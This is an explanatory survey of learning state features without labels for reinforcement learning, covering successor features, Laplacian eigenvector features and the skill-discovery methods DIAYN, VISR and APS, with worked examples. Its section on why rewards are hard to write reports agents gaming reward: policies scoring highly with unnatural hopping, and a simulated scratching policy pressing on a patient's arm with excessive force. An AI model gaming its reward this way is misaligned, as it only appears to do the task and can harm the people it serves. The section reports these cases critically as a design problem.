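# Learning state features without labels, for specifying rewards and transferring to new tasks

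## State features, rewards and successor features

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, the reward. Usually a designer writes a reward for a particular task and the agent trains on it, so each new task requires a new reward and a new round of training. In another family of methods, the agent first explores its environment with no reward or human labels, and learns to describe each situation by a short list of numbers, its state features. Someone then specifies a task as a set of weights on those numbers, and the agent can often perform it with little or no further training.

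### States, policies and values

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A state describes everything relevant about the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. A reward function r assigns a number to each state, and a policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state.

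Rewards arrive over time, and early ones count for more. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the rate: with γ = 0.5, a reward one step later counts half as much, and two steps later a quarter. The value of a policy is the discounted sum of reward that the agent can expect from following it. The action value Q is the same sum when the agent takes some chosen action a first and follows π from then on:

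Q^π(s, a) = E[ r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + … ]

E is the average over chance, and s₁, s₂, s₃ are the states the agent reaches after leaving s. The agent receives reward when it arrives in a state, so it receives none for starting in s. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) uses this convention. Some authors also count the starting state, which changes the values but not the argument.

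Q obeys the Bellman equation, a recursion in which Q^π(s, a) is the average of r(s′) + γ Q^π(s′, π(s′)) over possible next states s′. An agent can therefore learn Q from single steps of experience through temporal-difference learning, which moves its estimate for the current state toward the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. A policy π is optimal if, in every state, it picks the action with the highest value under its own Q^π.

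### Why rewards are hard to write

A designer who works with raw states has to turn "walk forward" or "scratch the patient's arm" into a formula over joint angles, contact forces or pixels. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) calls hand-coded rewards "notoriously difficult to specify". A reward given only on completion matches what the designer wants, but an untrained agent may almost never receive it. Extra rewards for partial progress speed up learning, but the agent can collect them without doing the task.

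*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes this trade-off and gives examples. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, comes with ready-made rewards for walking and crawling. Nine of 67 learned policies scored above 75% on those rewards, and human raters judged all nine unnatural, though there were only two raters, both co-authors. Scripted policies that hopped while facing backward or rocked in place earned comparable reward, and they are better evidence because they don't depend on any quirk of training. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching an itch scored well while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

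Rewards are hard to design partly because one number has to combine several competing aims, as *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, points out. Language models now write reward functions that typically far surpass those written by people. But most of that code is still a weighted sum of terms, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, later revisions mainly adjust the weights. If a reward is going to be a weighted sum anyway, perhaps its terms could come from the environment instead of a designer's intuition.

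### Explore, learn features, state the task

The methods that try this work in three stages. The agent first explores with no task, and stores each transition (state, action, next state) in a replay buffer. Since nothing outside rewards it, it often computes an intrinsic reward for itself, for instance a bonus for states it has rarely seen. Next comes the feature map φ, a function that turns each state into d numbers, which the agent learns from the stored transitions. Many methods train policies at this point as well. Everything up to here is pre-training. The task arrives last, in the form of d weights z, and the reward is

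r(s) = φ(s)·z = φ₁(s)z₁ + φ₂(s)z₂ + … + φ_d(s)z_d

The name "task vector" for the weights comes from *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019). The span of the features is the set of rewards that some choice of z reproduces exactly.

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, suggest thinking of features as salient events, such as picking up an object, going through a door or knocking into something. The weights then represent how much the agent should like or dislike each event. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give two examples of weights changing while the environment stays the same. An animal values water and food differently depending on whether it is thirsty or hungry, and a factory's production line stays stable while prices change.

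Features can serve two purposes. One is to specify a reward. Someone sets a weight for each feature, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the resulting reward. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, do this with features that people choose. For a car journey, these include the trip's duration, its cost, the peak acceleration and the passenger's satisfaction. To find the weights, they ask a person to compare pairs of made-up journeys. Each answer rules out the weights that disagree with it, and the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of features. (Only the direction of the weights matters, because multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no preference.) Lindner and colleagues also specify rewards with features, but use ones that a neural network learned from exploration data. Both methods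 make the reward easier to specify, since there are a few weights to find instead of a whole function of the raw state, but the agent still has to learn how to act.

Features can also be used to prepare policies in advance. During pre-training, the agent learns how much of each feature it would accumulate under many different policies, so that a suitable policy already exists when z is given. Zero-shot reinforcement learning is the strict form of this. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines it as allowing no further training or planning once the agent has the reward. Touati and colleagues observe that, if practicality were no concern, one could simply list all possible rewards up to some precision and train a policy for each. A scalable method has to exploit what the tasks have in common, and tasks in one environment share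 its dynamics, meaning where each action leads.

Features that serve as a vocabulary for rewards only have to distinguish the things people care about. If they are also used to prepare policies, a network must be able to predict their long-run totals. Di Ventura and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees this when the features come from a separate training objective.

### From counting states to counting features

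The technique for separating dynamics from reward goes back to Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Dayan's starting point was that an agent should generalize between two states to the extent that similar states follow them. The successor representation describes a state accordingly, by what comes after it. For a finite set of states and a fixed policy π it is a table, M^π, whose entry M^π(s, s̃) is the expected discounted number of visits to s̃ when the agent starts in s and follows π. The value of the policy is then

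V^π(s) = Σ M^π(s, s̃) r(s̃), summed over all states s̃

Each visit to a state gives the same reward, so the total reward from that state is visits times reward per visit. The table M^π summarizes the dynamics under π. If T is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under π and I is the identity matrix, then M^π = T(I − γT)⁻¹.

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reviews the benefits and limits of storing M^π. An agent that plans with a model of the world can adapt to a new reward, but it has to simulate many possible futures. An agent that has stored only Q acts quickly, but it must relearn Q when the reward changes. An agent that has stored M^π can re-evaluate its policy under a new reward with one multiplication. However, the table needs a finite list of states, stops being correct when the dynamics change, and belongs to one policy. In the paper's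 small maze, the expected discounted visits to one state on the way to the goal are 0.16 for an agent that moves at random and 0.66 for an agent that takes the shortest path.

Barreto and colleagues did away with the finite list by counting features instead of states. The successor features of a policy are the discounted sum of the features the agent will meet:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γ φ(s₂) + γ² φ(s₃) + … ]

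This is a list of d numbers, one running total per feature. Now suppose the reward is r(s) = φ(s)·z, and put that into the definition of Q:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁)·z + γ φ(s₂)·z + γ² φ(s₃)·z + … ]

= E[ φ(s₁) + γ φ(s₂) + γ² φ(s₃) + … ]·z

= ψ^π(s, a)·z

The middle step works because z is the same at every time step, so it can be moved outside both the sum and the average. ψ now holds everything about the dynamics and the policy, and z holds everything about the task. If φ has one entry per state, equal to 1 for the current state and 0 for all others, ψ is again the successor representation.

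Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation: ψ^π(s, a) is the average of φ(s′) + γ ψ^π(s′, π(s′)). Each feature takes the place of the reward in the equation for Q, so any method for learning Q can learn ψ. The equation contains no external reward, so an agent that already has φ can learn ψ for a given policy from unlabeled transitions.

### A three-state example

Suppose three states, A, B and C, lie in a row. The agent can stay where it is or move right, except in C, where it can only stay. The discount factor is 0.5, and the agent receives reward on arrival. Each state has two features, with φ(A) = (1, 0), φ(B) = (0, 1) and φ(C) = (1, 1).

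Take the policy that always moves right, starting from A. The agent arrives in B, then in C, and remains in C for good. Its successor features are

ψ = (0, 1) + ½(1, 1) + ¼(1, 1) + ⅛(1, 1) + … = (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (1, 2)

because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1. For the task vector (−1, 2) the value of this policy is −1 + 4 = 3. For the task vector (1, 0) it is 1. The agent relearns nothing between the two, and the second task costs it one multiplication per feature.

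The same arithmetic covers other ways of behaving from A:

| Behavior starting from A | ψ | Value for z = (−1, 2) | Value for z = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move right | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Always stay | (2, 0) | −2 | 2 |
| Move to B, then stay there | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 |

Always moving right is not the best policy for either task. Under (−1, 2), the rewards at A, B and C are −1, 2 and 1, so the agent should stop at B. Under (1, 0), it should never leave A, because A gives a reward of 1 immediately and reaching C requires passing through B, where the reward is 0. Successor features can instantly evaluate a policy under any task whose reward is in the span of the features, but they can't find a good policy by themselves.

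### From evaluating policies to choosing them

Barreto and colleagues addressed this with generalized policy improvement. The agent keeps a library of policies with their successor features. Given a new z, it computes ψ·z in each state for every policy and available action, then takes the action with the highest score under any policy. Barreto and colleagues proved that, when the successor features are exact, the resulting behavior is at least as good as every policy in the library and can be better than all of them.

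In the three-state example, suppose the library holds only "always right" and "always stay", and the task is (−1, 2). In A, the best score for moving right is 4, which comes from the successor features of "always stay" and corresponds to moving to B and then staying there. In B, staying scores 4 and moving on scores 2. So the agent goes to B and stays, which neither policy in the library does, and gets a value of 4. This is the best possible value, because no state gives a reward above 2 and 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4.

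The agent's possible loss, compared with optimal behavior, depends on its library of policies. Barreto and colleagues bounded this loss by 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of two terms. The first is the distance from the new task vector to the nearest one for which the library has an optimal policy, times the size of the largest feature vector. The second is the error in the estimated action values. An agent therefore does well on tasks close to those it has already solved. They tested the method in a simulated four-room space, where the agent picked up good objects and avoided bad ones on its way to a goal. The rewards for the three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in a row. The average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing old policies, which was itself roughly double that of ordinary Q-learning. The features in this experiment still depended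 on knowledge of the rewards. In one version the researchers supplied features that predicted the reward perfectly, and in the other the agent learned its features from the first 20 tasks.

A library has to store every policy separately and search through all of them. Borsa and colleagues replaced it with a single network. Their observation was that the policies worth having are the ones that are optimal for some task, so a task vector can serve as the name of a policy. Universal successor features are then a function ψ(s, a, z), which returns the successor features of the policy π_z, and π_z is the policy that acts greedily on them:

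π_z(s) = the action a that maximizes ψ(s, a, z)·z

The definition is circular, but training resolves this gradually. The agent draws a random z, takes a stored transition from s to s′, and moves ψ(s, a, z) toward φ(s′) + γ ψ(s′, π_z(s′), z). It repeats this for many transitions and values of z. The agent generates its own training rewards, φ·z, so no person has to supply any. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) still starts by identifying policies with task vectors in the same way.

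A theorem that Touati and colleagues credit to Borsa and colleagues justifies this approach. If ψ satisfies the definition above exactly, the policy π_z is optimal for every reward in the span of the features, r(s) = φ(s)·z. By the derivation of Q = ψ·z, the quantity ψ(s, a, z)·z is the action value of π_z for the reward r. By definition, π_z always picks the action that maximizes this quantity, so it is greedy with respect to its own Q, and any such policy is optimal. In the example, a perfectly trained ψ would return (0, 2) for moving right from A when z = (−1, 2), and the product is again 4.

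A trained network meets the "exactly" condition only approximately. Di Ventura and colleagues compare the error bounds of the two approaches. The three terms in the bound for a library are the distance to the nearest prepared task, the misfit between the true reward and φ·z, and the error in ψ. Universal successor features remove the distance term, but training one network to cover every z can increase the error in ψ. In a small grid world of 104 states, the methods they compared had similar total errors, and mostly reduced one source of error while increasing another.

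### Finding the weights

People rarely hand over a task as a list of weights on learned features. More often there is a reward function, or a set of states with a reward attached to each, and the agent has to compute z from that. The standard way is least squares, which picks the z that makes the squared difference between r(s) and φ(s)·z as small as possible on average over the states in the replay buffer. The solution has a closed form:

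z = (E[ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ ])⁻¹ E[ φ(s) r(s) ]

The first factor is the inverse of a d × d matrix that holds the average product of each pair of features. The inverse exists as long as no feature is a weighted sum of the others. The second factor is a list of d numbers, the average product of each feature with the reward. Touati and colleagues used d = 50 in most of their experiments, so the computation takes very little time compared with training a policy.

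In the example, suppose A, B and C are equally common in the buffer and have rewards −1, 2 and 1. Up to a common factor that cancels, the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the second list is (0, 3). The formula gives z = (−1, 2), which exactly recovers the weights that generated those rewards because the reward lies in the span. For any reward in the span, whatever the weights, C's reward is the sum of A's and B's. A reward given only for reaching C is therefore outside the span, and the formula returns only the closest approximation. The resulting policy is optimal for that approximation but may not be optimal for the real task. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some performance guarantees extend to rewards outside the span.

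Much therefore depends on φ, a dependence that Di Ventura and colleagues call "the curse of φ". Barreto and colleagues note that any reward can be written as φ·z, since the reward itself can be one of the features, but this requires knowing the task beforehand. Carvalho and colleagues found that most work up to 2024 used hand-designed features. An agent that learns φ before seeing any reward needs some other criterion for what information about a state to keep, and no later choice of weights can recover what it discards.

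## Laplacian features: a basis computed from which states lead to which

Unlabeled transitions record which states lead to which, but not rewards. The value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it, so values usually change gradually along these connections. One way to choose φ is therefore to keep the functions of the state that change most gradually. The graph Laplacian, a matrix used to study networks, gives a way to compute them.

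### Smooth functions on a graph

Treat every state as a point, and draw an edge between two states if the agent can step from one to the other. A function f on this graph assigns a number to each state. The Laplacian L turns f into a new function by comparing each state with its neighbors:

(Lf)(s) = Σ (f(s) − f(s̃)), summed over the neighbors s̃ of s

For most functions, the result has a different shape from f. An eigenvector is a function that keeps its shape, so that Lf = λf for some number λ, its eigenvalue. (Papers often write "eigenfunction" when the states are continuous.) Take the row of three states A, B and C from the earlier example, but let the agent move in both directions. L then has three eigenvectors:

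| Values at A, B, C | Eigenvalue λ | Squared changes along edges ÷ squared values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 ÷ 3 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 2 ÷ 2 |
| (1, −2, 1) | 3 | 18 ÷ 6 |

For any graph, the last column equals the eigenvalue, so sorting eigenvectors by eigenvalue orders them from smooth to choppy. Here the smoothest is constant, the next slopes from one end of the row to the other, and the last zigzags.

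On a larger map, the smoothest eigenvectors describe the layout. If a single door joins two rooms, a function that equals −1 in one room and +1 in the other changes only at the door, so it counts as very smooth. Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007), in *Proto-value Functions*, computed eigenvectors for a grid like this with 57 accessible states, using 3,463 transitions from a random walk. The second eigenvector was negative in one room and positive in the other, and the third varied within only one room. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall have nearly the same coordinates, but these features place them far apart, as they are for an agent that has to walk around the wall.

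Mahadevan and Maggioni called the eigenvectors proto-value functions because they intended them as building blocks for value functions. Let P be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under a fixed policy, and suppose the reward is an eigenvector f of P, with Pf = μf. Each step into the future multiplies the expected reward by μ, and discounting multiplies it by γ. Counting the reward in the starting state, the value is f(1 + γμ + γ²μ² + …) = f/(1 − γμ). With γ = 0.9, a component with μ = 1 is ten times as large in the value as in the reward, while one with μ = 0 stays the same size. The components with μ near 1 are smooth, so smooth components dominate long-run values even if the reward is jagged. (Recent papers usually define the Laplacian as I − P, after making P symmetric, so a small λ means a μ near 1.) In the two-room grid, with a reward in one far corner, 20 eigenvectors were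 enough to approximate the optimal values, including the sharp break at the wall. The argument covers only one fixed policy, and Mahadevan and Maggioni note that values can be far from smooth when γ is low.

The same series shows that the successor features of an eigenvector, under the policy that defines P, are a multiple of that eigenvector. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) calculates successor features from the eigenvectors rather than predicting them with a trained network.

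### From values to behaviors

An agent with proto-value functions still has to learn new weights by reinforcement learning for every reward, because the weights describe a value that is not known in advance. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, instead turned each eigenvector into a reward. For an eigenvector e, the agent receives e(s′) − e(s) when it moves from s to s′. It is rewarded for moving to states where e is higher, and it stops when it expects no further gain from any action. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so each one yields two behaviors, one that increases e and one that decreases it. Machado and colleagues called these behaviors eigenoptions. An option is a policy that the agent can start, follow for several steps and then leave. An eigenoption is close to the policy for a task vector with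 a single non-zero weight.

One test of whether eigenoptions help exploration computed how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to get from one random state to another. Adding only the first few eigenoptions increased that number, because one long option can undo dozens of single steps and the agent keeps returning to the same few places. With enough eigenoptions, the agent covered the space much faster than with single steps alone. The less smooth eigenvectors supplied shorter trips that the smoothest ones lacked, so a useful set of Laplacian features needs some range of smoothness, even for exploration. Options that only led to doorways, a popular choice at the time, slowed exploration in a four-room grid because the agent kept crossing between rooms and seldom reached the corners.

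### A loss that a neural network can minimize

These early methods computed eigenvectors from an explicit matrix. The work grows with the cube of the number of states, as *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) points out, so doubling the number of states multiplies it by eight. With camera images or joint angles, there is no finite list of states to begin with. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, replaced the matrix computation with a loss, a quantity that a neural network learns to make small. The network takes a state and outputs the d features φ(s), and the loss is

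½ E[ ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖² ] + β E[ (φ(u)·φ(v))² − ‖φ(u)‖² − ‖φ(v)‖² + d ]

Here s and s′ are consecutive states from the replay buffer, and u and v are states drawn independently from the same buffer. The symbol ‖·‖ stands for the length of a list of numbers, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

Minimizing the first term gives neighboring states similar features. The term is the smoothness measure from the table above, the average squared change along an edge, summed over the features. It would be useless alone, because a network that outputs the same features for every state makes it zero.

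The second term prevents this by keeping the features orthonormal. The average square of each feature should be 1, so that no feature shrinks to nothing, and the average product of any two different features should be 0, so that no feature repeats another. Wu and colleagues squared the violation of each condition and added up the results. Each violation is an average over states, and squaring an average estimated from one sample gives a biased answer. They instead multiplied estimates from two independent samples, which is why both u and v appear. The sum simplifies to the expression in the second bracket. Its first part penalizes two random states whose features point in the same or opposite directions, and the two negative parts reward long feature vectors. If all features were zero, the penalty would be βd.

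Training needs only pairs of consecutive states, not rewards. However, the strength of each edge depends on how often the data-gathering policy crossed it, so the features reflect that policy's behavior as well as the environment. For example, a door that the agent rarely used appears as a weak connection. One of the d features may also be constant, since a constant is perfectly smooth. Later methods usually discard it. This has no effect on which policy is best if the agent can't influence when episodes end, because a constant reward then adds the same amount to every policy's value.

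On a four-room grid with 152 states, Wu and colleagues' method approximated the span of the true eigenvectors more accurately than two earlier methods, whether the network's input was the state's index, its coordinates or an image of the map. They also used the features to write rewards for reaching a goal. Rewards based on distance in ordinary coordinates can leave an agent stuck against a wall, while distance in feature space reflects the route around it. In two mazes with walls, agents learned faster with a reward that was half feature distance and half a plain success signal than with the success signal alone or any reward based on coordinates. The method also performed best with a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to walk and navigate at the same time.

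The loss does not determine the features uniquely. Rotating them, which means replacing them with d perpendicular mixtures of themselves, changes no distance or dot product and so leaves the loss the same. *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (2021) found that features learned with Wu and colleagues' loss differed a lot from the true eigenvectors when compared one by one. Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023), in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, developed a loss that recovers the individual eigenvectors and their eigenvalues. This correction matters for eigenoptions, where each eigenvector serves as a reward on its own. It matters much less when a task is a weighted sum of all the features, because the rotated features can express the same sum with rotated weights.

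### Reaching any state on a ring

Touati and colleagues give an example of how few features can be enough. Suppose n states, numbered 0 to n − 1, form a ring, and the agent can step left or right. The obvious way to let it reach any goal is one-hot encoding, with a separate feature for each state, which takes n features. Two are sufficient:

φ(s) = (cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n))

The functions cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n) are the smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the ring's Laplacian. Averaging the cosine over the two neighbors of s gives cos(2π/n)·cos(2πs/n), which is the same wave scaled down slightly, and averaging the sine scales it by the same factor.

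To send the agent to a goal g, set the task vector to the goal's own features, z = φ(g). The reward is then

φ(s)·φ(g) = cos(2πs/n)cos(2πg/n) + sin(2πs/n)sin(2πg/n) = cos(2π(s − g)/n)

The reward equals 1 at the goal, falls equally on both sides, and is lowest at the far side of the ring. With n = 12 and g = 3, the reward is 1 at state 3, about 0.87 at states 2 and 4, 0.5 at states 1 and 5, and −1 at state 9. An agent that maximizes this reward takes the shorter way to the goal from any starting state. On a grid that wraps around in m directions, a sine and a cosine per direction are enough to specify such a reward for any goal. A 100 by 100 grid of this kind therefore needs only four features for its 10,000 possible goals.

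The natural reward for this task, 1 at g and 0 elsewhere, is not in the span of the two features. The least-squares formula from the previous section gives z = (2/n)φ(g). With n = 12, the fit is poor, since the fitted reward at the goal is only about 0.17 instead of 1. But the fitted reward still peaks at g, and only the direction of z matters, so the policy is still optimal.

Goals are a special class of tasks, though. Suppose that states 0 and 6 on the ring of 12 both give a reward. Their features are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which add to zero, so the agent has no preference among states. The next pair of eigenvectors, which complete two cycles around the ring instead of one, can represent this task because cos(4πs/12) peaks at both states. Each further pair adds finer detail. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) compares Laplacian features to a Fourier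 basis, the set of waves used to build arbitrary signals.

Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, bounded the cost of leaving out the finer waves. If the agent keeps the first k eigenvectors, its estimate of the optimal value is off by at most

‖r‖_G / ((1 − γ)√λ_{k+1})

where ‖r‖_G measures how much the reward r changes between connected states, and λ_{k+1} is the eigenvalue of the first eigenvector left out. Smooth rewards need few features and jagged ones need many. The bound is loose, however. Eigenvalues in their version of the Laplacian never exceed 2, so with γ = 0.99 it can't fall below about 70 times ‖r‖_G, however many features the agent keeps.

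In their four-room grid, with five eigenvectors, the policy for the fitted reward never reached the goal. A higher-level policy that chose a new task vector every six steps did reach it, by using three behaviors in sequence. This overcomes the limits of the span, but the agent has to train the higher-level policy on the new task, so the transfer is no longer strictly zero-shot.

### Which features are best?

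Laplacian features did well in Touati and colleagues' benchmark, second only to the forward-backward method, but smoothness is still a heuristic reason for choosing them. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asked which d features would give the highest average return on tasks drawn at random. Each task assigns rewards to state-action pairs, and Ollivier considered three families of tasks. In white-noise tasks, every pair gets an independent random reward. In goal tasks, only one randomly chosen pair gives a reward. Scattered tasks have a random number of such rewards, with random sizes and signs. None of the families favors smooth rewards, and most of the tasks lie outside the span of any small set of features.

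All three families have the same optimal features. To describe them, Ollivier uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the average action in the same state under a reference policy, typically the one that explored the environment. The best features are the rewards that produce the largest advantages for their size, because an agent only needs to know about a reward insofar as it affects which action is better. A constant reward has no such effect, so its advantages are all zero.

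In a deterministic environment with γ near 1, there is a simple formula. Let Δ = I − γP, where P holds the transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the reference policy. Its inverse, Δ⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …, is the successor representation with the starting point included. An asterisk marks the same matrix for time-reversed dynamics. The optimal features are the eigenfunctions of

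Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*

with the largest eigenvalues. Laplacian features are the eigenfunctions of Δ + Δ* with the smallest eigenvalues.

Both formulas favor slow, long-range variation, but the Laplacian averages forward and backward dynamics over a single step, while Ollivier's formula adds up the whole future before averaging the two directions. The results agree if the dynamics are reversible, meaning that in the long run every transition happens as often as its reverse. Physical systems with momentum are never reversible in this sense, since a robot moving forward can't return to its previous position and speed in one step. In the extreme case of a ring on which the agent can only move clockwise, the Laplacian still ranks smooth waves above choppy ones, but no wave has any value by Ollivier's criterion because the agent has no choices to make.

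The ranking also depends on the discount. With γ near 0, the best features are the least smooth ones, since the agent only has to compare the immediate rewards of its available actions. Ollivier also proved that minimizing the average squared Bellman error, where the Bellman error is the amount by which estimated values violate the Bellman equation, can't tell us which features to choose for white-noite or goal tasks. For these tasks, the average depends only on the number of features.

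The optimality result has a serious restriction, because it holds only when Ollivier heavily penalizes policies for deviating from the reference policy, and even then up to an error that shrinks with the square of the penalty. Under such a large penalty, the agent can improve only slightly on the reference policy. Ollivier defends the assumption by arguing that an agent trained on a fixed set of data shouldn't stray far from it. But if a random walk gathered the data, a useful policy will look nothing like the reference, and the theorem doesn't establish which features are best then. The paper also gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features. Its main support for using Laplacian features in practice is that they resemble the optimal ones more closely than most alternatives do.

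### What least squares assumes about the task

*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025), a companion paper, dropped the penalty and optimized average performance over a prior, an assumed probability distribution of tasks. It showed that under a white-noise prior, acting on the reward's least-squares projection onto the features is the best possible policy on average for those features, even though almost no individual reward lies in their span. Since z has only d numbers, many different rewards lead to the same z. The agent can't tell them apart, so its best policy is the one that is optimal for their average. Under a white-noise prior, the parts of the rewards that the projection discards are independent of z and average to zero, so the average reward is exactly φ(s)·z.

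This isn't true for every prior. Suppose a corridor has five positions, numbered −2 to 2, and the position number is the only feature. Least squares gives z = 0.1 for a goal at position 1 and z = 0.2 for a goal at position 2. Both fitted rewards increase to the right, so the agent walks to position 2 in either case. If the prior included only single-goal tasks, an agent using it could infer the goal's position from z and stop there.

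Ollivier also gives procedures for training the features on a chosen prior, which can give strange results. Suppose the agent can reach every state and stay there, γ is close to 1, and there is only one feature. For white noise, or any other prior in which rewards follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the best feature is zero everywhere except at two states, where it is positive at one and negative at the other. The agent compares the rewards at those two states, goes to the better one and ignores all other states. A prior that favors smooth rewards only changes the two states where the feature is nonzero.

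For the same white-noise tasks and a discount near 1, one paper's features are broad waves and the other's are isolated spikes, because the papers differ in how freely the agent may act. An agent that has to stay close to an exploratory policy collects reward over wide areas, so broad trends matter, but if it can go straight to one state and remain there, only the reward at that state matters. Ollivier regards the spikes as a sign that bell-curve priors don't match the tasks people care about, and suggests mixing these priors with sparse goals, which force the features to distinguish locations everywhere. It is unclear how well such mixtures work.

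The white-noise objective is the same as the objective of VISR, the method in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, except in how it scales φ and z. This is unexpected because VISR was designed to make an agent's behaviors as distinguishable as possible.

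## Features learned by seeking diverse behavior: DIAYN, VISR and APS

Laplacian features describe only the transitions in the replay buffer, so an agent that has never left the first room learns features of that room only. Another group of methods collects data and learns features at the same time. The agent practices many behaviors, called skills, and earns more reward when the skill it is practicing is easier to recognize from the states it visits.

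### Mutual information between skills and states

Each skill has a code z, and the policy takes both the state and the code as input. Mutual information measures how much a visited state S reveals about the code Z:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(Z) is the entropy of the code, the average of −log p(z), and measures the uncertainty about the code before seeing a state. H(Z | S) is the average uncertainty after seeing one. With four equally likely skills, H(Z) is log 4, or about 1.39. If each skill keeps to its own quarter of a map, one state is enough to identify the skill, and the mutual information is also 1.39. If all four skills visit the same states equally often, the mutual information is zero.

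Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(S) − H(S | Z), the spread of all visited states minus the average spread within one skill. Algorithms can only estimate the terms in either expression, so which expression they use affects how the agent behaves.

### DIAYN: a policy and a discriminator

DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*, uses the first expression. At the start of an episode the agent draws a skill code at random and keeps it until the end. A second network, the discriminator, takes each visited state and outputs q(z | s), its estimated probability for each skill. Training makes the discriminator better at predicting the code the agent was using, while the policy learns to maximize the intrinsic reward

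log q(z | s) − log p(z)

With four skills, this reward is 0 when the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 0.25, which is no better than chance. It rises to 1.39 when the discriminator is certain and right, and falls to −0.92 when it gives the right skill a probability of only 0.1. On average, the reward is a lower bound on the mutual information, so the two networks increase the same quantity.

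A slight difference in posture can be enough to distinguish two skills, which would leave the agent with many near-copies of one behavior. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore added a bonus for acting randomly. To stay recognizable while acting randomly, a skill must visit states far from those the other skills visit. They also gave the discriminator states instead of actions, because some actions, such as gripping a cup a little harder, have no visible effect.

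A simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many curves, but never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a controller that chose a new skill every 10 or 100 steps. Using this controller, the cheetah learned to jump hurdles and the ant learned to visit five waypoints in order. Standard algorithms without skills did poorly on both tasks.

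However, DIAYN's reward reaches its maximum once the discriminator recognizes every skill with certainty, so the agent gains nothing by spreading out further. The codes are also only labels, so no formula turns a new reward function into a code. For a new task, Eysenbach and colleagues tried the skills, picked the one with the highest reward and trained it further.

### VISR: a skill code that is also a task vector

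VISR removes the second limitation by changing the form of the discriminator. The code z becomes a list of d numbers with length 1, in other words a direction, and the discriminator outputs a direction φ(s) for each state. The probability of a code is then proportional to exp(φ(s)·z), which is highest when the two directions agree. As Liu and Abbeel (2021) explain in *APS*, taking the logarithm gives

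log q(z | s) = φ(s)·z + constant

The constant is the same in every state because all the φ(s) have equal length, so the agent can ignore it. The intrinsic reward is then φ(s)·z, the same formula that defines a task's reward from its task vector. The discriminator's output therefore serves as state features, and practicing a skill means practicing the task with the same z.

To train φ, the agent maximizes the average of φ(s)·z over the states it visited while following z. The best φ(s) is then the average code z of the skills that visit s, scaled to length 1. Suppose codes have two numbers and skills with codes near (1, 0) happen to drift east early in training. The features of eastern states turn toward (1, 0), which raises the reward those skills earn in the east, so they go there more reliably. At the same time, the agent learns universal successor features ψ(s, a, z) for these rewards.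 Given a task, the agent finds z by least squares and uses the policy it has already learned for that z.

VISR explores poorly, though. Its distribution of codes is fixed, so H(Z) never changes and the agent can only reduce H(Z | S). It gets no reward for reaching a new state unless that state helps to identify the code.

### APS: a bonus for uncrowded states

Liu and Abbeel switched to the other expression, H(S) − H(S | Z), whose first term grows as the agent visits a wider range of states. Nobody knows the true distribution of states, so APS estimates its entropy from the distances between samples. If a state's nearest neighbors in the replay buffer are far away, the agent has rarely been near it. The full intrinsic reward is

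φ(s)·z + log(1 + average of ‖φ(s) − φ(s_j)‖^d over the k nearest neighbors s_j)

The APS experiments used d = 5, so neighbors at a distance of 1 give a bonus of 0.69, while neighbors at half that distance give 0.03. The agent measures these distances in feature space, so it gets no novelty bonus for a new state whose features match those of familiar ones. APS also trains ψ(s, a, z)·z to predict the sum of both parts of the reward. ψ therefore reflects the exploration bonus as well as the total of future features, and some of that bonus remains in the values APS uses for a new task.

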